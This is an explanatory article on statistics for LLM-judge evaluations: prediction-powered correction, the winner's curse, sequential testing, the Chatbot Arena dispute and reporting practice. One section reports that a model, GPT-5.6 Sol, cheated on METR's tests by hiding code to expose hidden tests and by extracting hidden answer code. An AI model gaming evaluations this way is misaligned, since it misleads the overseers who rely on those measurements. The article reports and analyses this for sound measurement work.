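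An evaluator may also have several judges to choose from. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) divides a fixed budget among several judges and the responses they score. It points out that a small specialised judge may be more reliable in its field than an expensive general one, and that a frontier model may be wasted on easy items.

### Several policies at once

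If the aim is to rank policies, giving each the same number of labels can be wasteful. Once a policy is clearly in last place, more labels for it hardly affect the ranking, while two policies that perform similarly may need hundreds more. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) therefore uses the results so far to choose which model to evaluate next, until the budget runs out.

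When two policies answer the same prompts, we can also tune the judge for comparing them. Dorner and colleagues give a formula for weights that minimise the variance of the estimated difference, though these are not always the best weights for estimating each policy's value separately. Each pair of policies then has its own weights, so a policy no longer has a single score, and the comparisons could rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

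Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, go further and pool information across models, prompts and judges. They assume that a few underlying skills explain most of the scores. The capability of model i on prompt j, as seen by rater k, is

Ψ_ijk = Σ_r Θ_ir A_jr Γ_kr

Here Θ_ir is the model's proficiency in skill r, A_jr is how much the prompt requires that skill, and Γ_kr is how much the rater cares about it. The researchers used ten skills and fitted the formula in two stages:

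1. They estimated the skills of the models and the demands of the prompts from a large number of judge scores.
2. They kept those estimates fixed and used the human labels only to learn how much people care about each skill, along with the cutoffs between rating levels.

The second stage estimates only a dozen or so numbers, so it needs few labels. The judges don't have to agree with people. If a judge rewards length and people don't, the second stage can give little weight to the skill that reflects length, as long as the first stage has separated that skill from the others.

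The researchers tested the method on human ratings of image generators (Gecko), ratings of language models (BigGen Bench) and about 5,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. It generally predicted human ratings better than methods that didn't use judge scores. With 10% of the human labels, it could tell several models apart within individual prompt categories.

It also predicted the average result of a model with no human labels. When the researchers left out each model's labels in turn, the predictions were close to the true averages. On Gecko and Chatbot Arena, the predictions mostly had the correct sign, which shows whether a model wins more often than it loses. The test covered only 18 models, four each on Gecko and BigGen Bench and ten on Chatbot Arena.

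Such a prediction depends on transport, like any correction carried over to a new policy. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the new model's skill from the judges' scores alone, so a model that exploits a weakness shared by all the judges will appear more skilled than it is.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the first stage had no error. The justification is that judge scores are cheap enough to collect in numbers that make this error negligible. More scores do reduce the sampling error, but they can't correct the formula if ten skills don't describe the models well. Using fewer skills makes the intervals even narrower, even when it makes the predictions worse.

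The paper found Llama 3.3 70B significantly better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8% of Chatbot Arena prompts and not significantly different on another 24%. It concludes that Llama could replace Gemini on the combined 32% with no loss in performance. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally good, and people had never compared them on most of the prompts. To support the replacement, an evaluator could label both models' responses to a random sample of prompts from that 32% and test whether Llama's loss is below a margin chosen in advance.

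## Choosing a policy, a judge or a stopping point with the same labels

The intervals so far assume that the evaluator fixed the policy, the judge and the number of labels before seeing any results. Evaluators often make these choices using the same labels they use for the estimate. The estimate can then be biased, even if the method is unbiased when the choices are fixed in advance.

### The best of ten equal policies

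Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 0.60, and the evaluator labels 400 responses from each on separate prompts. Each mean is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.0245, but the policy with the highest mean probably had a lucky sample. The highest of ten independent normal variables is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their shared mean, so the highest mean will overstate that policy's value by about 3.8 percentage points.

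| Equally good policies | Winner's average overestimate | Coverage of the winner's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 95% |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 88% |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 78% |
| 20 | 4.6 points | 60% |
| 50 | 5.5 points | 28% |

With two policies, the interval still covers the true value 95% of the time, but when it misses, it is nearly always too high. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the usual interval is valid for a candidate named in advance, but not for whichever candidate ranks first.

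Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that this happens whenever someone chooses the option with the highest estimate. The argument has three steps:

1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option.
2. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average.
3. The winner's true value can't be higher than that of the truly best option.

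So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and higher if the choice could be wrong.

The winner's expected overestimate shrinks as the true differences between the options grow, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation of three options. When the true values are one standard error apart, the overestimate is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22. For policies with 400 labels each, 0.54 standard errors is 1.3 points.

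When policies A and B are compared, the winner's estimated value is about 0.7 points too high. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes this error from regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong option. Here, the evaluator wrongly chooses A about 12% of the time and loses 4 points each time, so the expected regret is about 0.5 points.

Using the same prompts for every policy can also reduce the overestimate. If the policies' labels have a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 3.8 to 2.7 points for ten equal policies.

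Choosing by raw judge scores also tends to pick a policy for which the judge's bias is more favourable than average. If that bias varies between the ten policies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will look about 4.6 points better than the average bias would explain, however many responses the judge scores.

### Fresh labels for the winner

The simplest remedy is to choose the policy with one set of labels and estimate its value with another. Instead of labelling 400 responses from each of ten policies, the evaluator could label 360 from each and then 400 new ones from the winner, for the same total of 4,000. The new labels give an unbiased estimate with the usual interval of ±0.048, and the standard errors of the estimates used to choose the winner rise by only 5%. The evaluator shouldn't pool the two sets, because the winner of ten equal policies would then still look almost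 2 points too good.

If the labelling is finished, the evaluator can split the labels in half, choose on one half and estimate on the other. Cross-fitting uses all the labels, but the evaluator may choose a different policy on each half, and the averaged estimate then doesn't describe either one.

Splitting the labels also makes the choice worse. With 200 labels each, the evaluator would choose A over B about 20% of the time, compared with 12% with 400 each. Berman and colleagues therefore recommend using all the data to choose when the aim is to deploy the best option.

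### Shrinkage toward the mean

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction instead, which moves each estimate toward a prior mean. Berman and colleagues use a version that learns the prior from the data:

v_k = α_k Ȳ_k + (1 − α_k) μ̄, with α_k = σ_μ²/(σ_μ² + SE_k²)

Here Ȳ_k is policy k's label mean, μ̄ is the average over all the policies, and σ_μ² is the variance of the policies' true values. The evaluator estimates σ_μ² by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance of the label means.

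Suppose the ten policies average 0.60 and their true values have a standard deviation of 0.03. With 400 labels each, α is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0006) = 0.60. A policy with a label mean of 0.66 then gets an estimate of 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.06 = 0.636. A policy with a label mean of 0.68 from only 100 labels has an α of 0.27, so its estimate is 0.622 and it ranks below the first.

This method needs no extra labels, but its estimate of σ_μ² is very noisy when there are only a few policies. It can also pull down a policy that really is much better than the rest. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports less bias and better coverage than existing methods in the developers' own tests at Meta, even when the model's assumptions were wrong.

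### Intervals that allow for the choice

The evaluator can also make the intervals wide enough to cover all ten policies at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by ten, which widens each interval from ±0.048 to ±0.069. If all ten intervals contain their true values at least 95% of the time, the winner's interval does too, although its centre is still too high.

Other methods try to avoid paying for policies that were never likely to win:

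- Conditional intervals use the distribution of the winner's estimate given that it won. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that these intervals are often very wide when several candidates are close, and that their expected length is infinite.
- The hybrid method from Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, limits that length by combining conditional intervals with simultaneous ones.
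- Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" concentrates on the strongest candidates and approaches the ordinary interval as the winner's lead grows.

With ten policies and a standard error of 0.0245, the zoom correction's formula starts to improve the lower end of the interval only when the other policies are about 27 points behind the leader. For closely matched policies, 400 fresh labels usually work better.

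Berman and colleagues compared many of these methods in simulation and found that none was best overall. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equally good, and no correction was needed when they were far apart. With 0/1 outcomes and small samples, intervals from sample splitting and the hybrid method contained the true value less often than they should. Most of the simulations had only 20 to 100 observations. Policies A and B, with 400 labels each, are about as hard to separate as the closely matched treatments in those simulations.

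The same problem affects significance tests. If an evaluator compares nine candidate policies with the current one and all ten are equally good, there is about a 27% chance that at least one 95% interval for a difference excludes zero. A Bonferroni correction brings that chance below 5%, but each comparison then needs about two thirds more labels to keep the same power.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

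Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies tested unreleased models there before publishing a score for one. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Between January and March 2025, they collected about 5,900 comparisons and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They traced 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards, and ten to Google. These counts show that companies had many chances to select among their models, but they don't measure how much selection raised the companies' scores.

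To measure the gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference between the identical copies to ordinary noise, because their intervals overlap. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points. But with margins that wide, a company that submitted the same model twice and published the higher score would gain about 6 points on average from the noise.

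The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains from testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated variants centred on a score of 1200, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation mixes sampling noise with real differences between variants. Choosing a variant that people really prefer doesn't bias its score.

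LMArena's own simulation used identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. LMArena gives the bias as proportional to √(log M/n), where M is the number of variants and n is the number of votes for each. That implies a bias of about 10 points for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, or about 17 points with 1,000 votes each. Both biases are much smaller than 100 points, but could still change the order of closely matched models.

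LMArena adds that the bias disappears as new users vote, but if the old votes still count, an equal number of new ones only halves it. LMArena (2025) now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Its policy lets every company test several variants, subject to capacity. New votes can correct the released model's score, but readers still don't learn how many other variants the company tested.

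### Choosing a judge by its agreement

An evaluator who tries ten judge prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 400 labels has the same problem. Suppose all ten have the error rates of policy A's judge but make their mistakes on different items. Each has a true agreement rate of 82%, and estimating that rate from 400 labels gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so the best of the ten will agree with about 85% of the labels.

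| | True value | On the labels used to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 85% |
| False accepts | 12% | 10% |
| False rejects | 6% | 5% |
| Mean residual | −0.060 | −0.050 |
| PPI estimate of θ | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate of θ | 0.600 | 0.615 |

The correction is too small, as it is when an evaluator rewrites a prompt to fit the labels, so the estimate moves toward the judge's raw score of 0.66. If false accepts and false rejects were equally common, the agreement rate would still be too high, but the PPI estimate would be right on average.

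Prompts for the same model usually share most of their mistakes, so there is less chance that one scores well by luck. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the agreement rate would be only 1.3 points too high and the PPI estimate would be off by less than half a point. Choosing among closely spaced thresholds causes even less error, because neighbouring thresholds give the same verdict on most items. An optimiser that tries thousands of prompts can cause much larger errors.

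Sample splitting removes this bias too. The evaluator could choose the prompt with 100 labels and use the other 300 for the correction. For policy A, the PPI++ interval would widen from ±0.038 to ±0.044. Cross-fitting avoids most of that loss:

1. Divide the 400 labelled items into five folds of 80.
2. Set one fold aside and choose the prompt that agrees best with the other 320 labels.
3. Average that prompt's scores over the judged set, and add its mean residual on the 80 items set aside.
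4. Repeat for each fold and average the five estimates.

Each label is used to correct only a prompt that was chosen without it, and all 400 labels contribute to the correction. If the evaluator chooses different prompts for different folds, the judge has to score the judged set with each of them. The evaluator must also choose prompts by a fixed rule. If someone reads all 400 labels while rewriting a prompt, labels from every fold have influenced it, so the evaluator needs new labels for the correction.

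Choosing the correction method after seeing the results also causes bias. If the evaluator of policy A calculates both the label mean and the PPI++ estimate and reports the higher one, the reported value is about 0.6 points too high on average.

### Stopping when the result is significant

Labels often arrive in batches, so an evaluator may check the result after each batch and stop as soon as the interval for the difference between two policies excludes zero. Each check gives chance another opportunity to produce a false finding. If the policies are equally good and the checks are evenly spaced, the probability of at least one false finding is:

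| Checks | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

With unlimited labels and checks, the interval would eventually exclude zero even if there were no difference at all.

Early stopping also exaggerates real differences. With 100 shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the observed difference between A and B must be at least 9.6 points to be significant. An evaluator who stops after those 100 prompts because the difference is significant will report more than twice the true difference of 4 points.

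A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, designed for repeated checks. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance that all its intervals contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes this difference as moving "for every sample size" inside the probability statement. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, even if the decision to stop depends on the data (*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences*, 2021).

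Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions that are valid in small samples without assuming a normal distribution, and whose widths shrink to zero. For normally distributed data, a common formula for the margin after t labels is

SE_t × √{(1 + 1/x)[ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1/0.05)]}

where SE_t is the ordinary standard error and x is t divided by a constant that the evaluator chooses in advance. A constant of about 49 makes the sequence narrowest, relative to an ordinary interval, at 400 labels. For policy A, this gives approximately:

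| Labels | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.096 | ±0.159 |
| 400 | ±0.048 | ±0.074 |
| 1,600 | ±0.024 | ±0.038 |
| 10,000 | ±0.010 | ±0.017 |

At 400 labels, the confidence sequence is 55% wider, so it needs about 2.4 times as many labels for the same margin. The evaluator can offset some of this increase by stopping early when one policy is clearly better.

The interval can be narrower if the evaluator plans the checks in advance. With five evenly spaced checks, using an interval of 2.41 standard errors on either side at each check keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. This interval is only 23% wider than an ordinary one, but the guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator adds a sixth check because the fifth was almost significant.

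## Reporting the estimate and its uncertainty

Suppose the evaluator of policy A publishes a single sentence:

> Policy A gives good responses to 66% of prompts, plus or minus 0.9 points (95% confidence interval, 10,000 responses).

The arithmetic is right, but the true value is 60%. Readers can't tell that a model did all the scoring, and the large sample makes the claim look stronger than an honest estimate from 400 labels would. A better report takes about a paragraph:

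> About 60% of policy A's answers to customer questions meet the standard of the company's support experts (95% interval: 56–64%). This estimate is for English-language questions from September 2026. The company drew 10,400 of these questions at random and collected one answer to each. Three experts divided a random 400 of the answers between them and accepted 240. A language-model judge scored all 10,400 and accepted 66%. It accepted 90% of the answers that the experts accepted (interval: 86–93%) and rejected 70% of those that they rejected (62–77%). PPI++ combines the labels with the judge's scores, using a correction fitted only on policy A's answers. The interval allows for the sampling of questions and answers and for error in the correction, but not for differences between the experts. If the experts' acceptance rates varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval would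 widen to 53–67%. The company chose the policy and the judge's prompt on earlier data and tried no alternatives on these labels.

Readers can calculate from the error rates that the judge accepted 216 + 48 = 264 of the 400 labelled answers, or 66%, the same share as in the full set. A gap of more than about five percentage points would suggest that the labelled answers weren't a random sample.

Leaving out any of these details could hide a substantial error:

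| Detail | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| How the evaluator drew the items | With 200 labels on accepted answers and 200 on rejected ones, PPI without weights gives 66% |
| Who labelled them | Differences between three experts could widen the labels' own margin from ±4.8 to ±7.4 points |
| Numbers of labels and judge scores | The 10,000 judge scores add only as much precision as 235 labels |
| Estimator | From the same data, Rogan–Gladen gives ±6.3 points and PPI++ gives ±3.8 |
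| The judge's error rates | A judge that agrees with the experts on 82% of answers could be off by up to 18 points |
| Source of the correction | With A's error rates, Rogan–Gladen puts policy B at 53% instead of 64% |
| What the interval covers | Treating the error rates as exact shrinks Rogan–Gladen's margin from ±6.3 to ±1.5 points |
| Number of variants | The best of ten equally good policies looks 3.8 points too good |

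### Checklists for evaluators

Fiedler gives a checklist of seven points for reports that rely on a judge:

1. State what the evaluation estimates and whether the result is a raw judge score or a corrected one. For a corrected score, name the estimator and describe how the labels were used.
2. Treat estimating one policy's value and comparing two policies as separate tasks.
3. Give the number of labels behind the correction, and say whether each policy has its own correction or several share one. Sharing needs a justification.
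4. Give confidence intervals and say what randomness they represent. If two policies answered the same prompts, keep the pairs together when resampling.
5. Give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, also give the difference in J between the policies, with an interval.
7. If these figures look bad, make a weaker claim. Don't pick whichever estimator gives the most favourable answer.

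The intervals in the fifth point matter because J is often uncertain. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's biology answers, the estimate of J was 0.09 and its interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance.

The sixth point should also include the difference in each error rate, because opposite changes can cancel in J. The checklist omits who provided the labels and how many policies and judges the evaluator tried.

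Miller's recommendations on clustering, pairing and power address sampling error. But Lee and colleagues point out that such methods assume the grader's scores are correct. An evaluator could therefore follow all of Miller's advice and still publish a biased estimate, such as the 66% for policy A.

According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), authors should explain how they calculated their error bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. For policy A's labels, the standard deviation is 49 points and the standard error is 2.4, so an unlabeled "±" can be very misleading. Authors should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative failure rates.

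### Official guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network NAAIMES, recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent). It also recommends that evaluators keep the judge's logs and record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

In January NIST, the US standards institute, released draft guidance whose third part covers analysis and reporting, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST also asks for confidence intervals or standard errors in the draft, and advises evaluators not to generalise beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

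The Canadian AI Safety Institute covers judges in more detail in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED. The institute asks evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and model version, how far people checked its verdicts, and the evaluators' relationship with the developer. Some details should stay private, such as dangerous test questions or methods for getting around a model's safeguards, but evaluators can still describe how they built and validated the test.

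This guidance is sensible, but the parts about uncertainty are too general to rule out the misleading sentence about policy A, since that sentence includes a confidence interval. NAAIMES mentions prediction-powered inference only as an option. An evaluator could validate the judge following the guidance, report 82% agreement and still use 66% as the headline estimate. Asking evaluators for the judge's error rates and a corrected estimate would prevent this.

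NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final result, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. A 400-item test would then leave 80 to 120 items for the final estimate, with a margin of about ±9 to ±11 points for a policy like A. Keeping the two sets separate prevents the selection bias described earlier, but a small test may not have enough items for both.

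### Ranges for what the data can't settle

More labels can't correct every error, such as the one that arises when experts skip the hardest answers. An evaluator can then report a sensitivity range, which shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions:

1. Identify a quantity that the data can't determine, such as the share of skipped answers that are good.
2. Choose a plausible range for it and explain the choice.
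3. Recalculate the estimate at each end of the range.
4. Calculate the confidence interval at each end too, and report the lowest and highest limits.

Suppose experts skip 20 of policy A's 400 answers and accept 60% of the rest. If all 20 skipped answers are bad, the share of good answers is 57%, and if all 20 are good, it is 62%. Sampling error widens this range to about 52–67%. More labels would narrow it toward 57–62%, but narrowing it further would require labeling the skipped answers.

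The table shows ranges for several assumptions, without sampling error:

| Unknown | Assumption | Share of good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the 5% of answers that experts skipped | None to all are good | 57–62% |
| Bad answers that experts accept by mistake | 0–5% of bad answers | 58–60% |
| Good answers that experts reject by mistake | 0–5% of good answers | 60–63% |
| Type of errors by a judge with 82% agreement, without using the labels | All false accepts to all false rejects | 48–84% |

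The last row uses only the judge's acceptance rate of 66% and its agreement rate. An evaluator who publishes only those two figures has shown that the true value is between 48% and 84%, a much wider range than the ±0.9-point confidence interval around the raw score.

In the earlier example with nine confirmed failures in 10,000 responses, the estimated failure rate is 0.10–0.20% if the judge catches between 45% and 90% of failures. Sampling error widens this range to about 0.05–0.38%. The evaluator can narrow it by learning more about the judge's sensitivity or by screening more responses, but screening more responses reduces only the sampling error.

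A sensitivity range depends on its assumptions, and an evaluator can narrow it by choosing favourable ones. It therefore helps to report how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose we claim that most of policy A's answers are good. If the experts never reject good answers, they would have to accept 20% of bad answers by mistake to make a true share of 50% look like 60%. Once we allow for sampling error in the 400 labels, mistakenly accepting about 10% of bad answers would be enough to cast doubt on the claim. Readers who know the experts can judge whether such error rates are plausible.

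An evaluator also needs to account for prompt wording and the choice of judge, which Messing warns can cause enough variation to reverse a conclusion. Trying many prompt wordings lets the evaluator estimate the variation they cause and include it in the standard error. If there are only two judges, publishing both results is clearer.

### How cheating changed METR's estimate

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depended heavily on one scoring choice. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It runs the model on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

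Sol often cheated. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
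|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval for the standard method contains neither of the other estimates, because it covers only the randomness left after METR chose a scoring rule. If METR had published only "11.3 hours (5–40)", readers wouldn't have known how much the estimate depended on that choice.

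The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model completes tasks by permitted means, given that it sometimes chooses to cheat, while counting it as success measures how well the model can get tasks marked as complete by any means.

If we want to know how well Sol would have done without a chance to cheat, the cheating attempts are missing data, like the answers that policy A's experts skipped. The standard method assumes that Sol would have failed all of those attempts, and the most generous method assumes that it would have succeeded at all of them. The two estimates are the ends of a sensitivity range. Even the lower end could be too high, because any cheating that METR didn't detect counts as success.

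Discarding the attempts where Sol cheated assumes that they resemble the attempts where it didn't. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for this estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The scoring rule affects Sol's ranking too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Either of the other estimates would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6.

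METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because the scores came from Sol's developer and a new model can depart from a trend. But METR's claim is also weaker than a precise time horizon, which is the response Fiedler recommends in the seventh point.

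METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. According to METR, the review didn't change its conclusions, but readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Rankings without levels, and levels without rankings

An evaluator can sometimes rank two policies without knowing either one's value accurately. Suppose the same three experts label both policies, and one expert is unusually strict. If that strictness lowers both policies' scores by the same amount, it cancels in the difference. The evaluator can then report which policy is better, even if each policy's value is uncertain by several points because of the experts' standard.

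A large gap can also be enough to rank two policies. If a judge accepts 85% of one policy's responses and 45% of another's, and agrees with experts on 82% of each, the true values are between 67% and 100% and between 27% and 63%. These ranges don't overlap, so the first policy is better unless sampling error is large. The evaluator can report that ranking but shouldn't claim a 40-point difference.

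The reverse can happen too. With 400 labels per policy and separate prompts for each, PPI++ would typically put policy A at 60% and policy B at 64%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. The interval for the difference would be about −1 to +9 points. The evaluator can report both values and say that B is probably better, but can't claim to have established that.

Evaluators should publish an interval for the difference between two policies, and readers shouldn't compare the separate intervals by eye, because overlapping intervals don't always rule out a significant difference. For example, two policies with label means of 60% and 67%, from 400 separate prompts each, have overlapping intervals but differ significantly at the 5% level. The evidence would be stronger still if they had answered the same prompts with a correlation of 0.5. ISED gives an example in which one model answers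 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, and another answers 87. It correctly warns that this difference may mean nothing, but the reason it gives, that the intervals overlap, doesn't hold in every case.

ISED also describes a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions. That range would need to be wider than a confidence interval, because the second score varies too. The score on a second test of the same size would fall inside the first test's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

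### When to withhold a number

An estimate with a wide interval can still be worth reporting. With fifty labels from policy A, the margin would be about ±14 points, which is still narrow enough to rule out a value of 80%.

A single headline number does more harm than good when it depends mainly on a choice the evaluator can't justify, as with Sol's time horizon. The same is true when the data provide little evidence on the question. In Fiedler's biology test, for example, Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates couldn't show which model was better, and the useful finding was that the evaluator needed a better judge or more labels. Landesberg and Narayan's rule against reporting a value when too many judge scores fall outside the labelled range serves a similar purpose.

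Withholding results can create selection bias. If a company publishes good results and calls bad ones unreliable, its published results will be too favourable on average. The evaluator can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make a result unreportable. NAAIMES describes a form of preregistration in which evaluators document and approve the experiments and draft reports before they get access to the model. Publishing the rejected figures, as METR did, also helps because readers can then judge the decision to reject them.

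### What evaluators report in practice

Reviews of benchmark papers suggest that most don't measure uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), apparently describing the same review, reports that 16% of the benchmarks had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. It adds that differences reported without such tests may still be real. *BetterBench* (2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most didn't report whether their results were statistically significant.

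Adding intervals wouldn't fix every benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* also reports that 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means including items because they were easy to obtain. Ordinary intervals don't account for the bias this can cause.

Evaluations with a judge have a further problem. Lee and colleagues say that they typically report the raw score without an interval.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models, which account for results that come in groups, as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". In its tests, methods that ignored the groups gave biased estimates and could find differences between AI models where there were none. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a Bayesian method for this kind of data. The institute's approach can include a term for the difference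 between human and automated graders, so that the analysis accounts for a grader's leniency.

There is less evidence on how companies report results for their own models. *Measuring what Matters* focused on papers from leading conferences, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also doesn't count how often companies give intervals or describe their graders in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that performance reports from developers and researchers often lack details readers need to assess validity. Their post for NIST gives no figures, so it's hard to say how common the problem is.

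### The case for a short headline

Many readers will remember only one number, and a manager choosing a policy may not read a paragraph about sensitivity and sampling. A long list of equally prominent caveats can also hide the one that matters. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists understandable headline findings, along with uncertainty estimates and technical detail, as an area of agreement among the Network's members. NAAIMES likewise describes averages as useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own.

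A headline estimate can include its uncertainty and still be short. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the time horizon "between 75m and 350m (point estimate 2h42m)". The range comes first, so a reader who stops there won't mistake the estimate for an exact measurement. For policy A, "about 60%, probably between 56% and 64%" is only slightly longer than the misleading "66%".

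The best figure to report first also depends on the decision. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to ask which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a company will launch policy A only when more than half of its answers are good, the lower end of the interval is the most useful figure. If a safety test finds no failures in 400 responses, it is better to report the failure rate as "probably below 0.75%" than as "0%".
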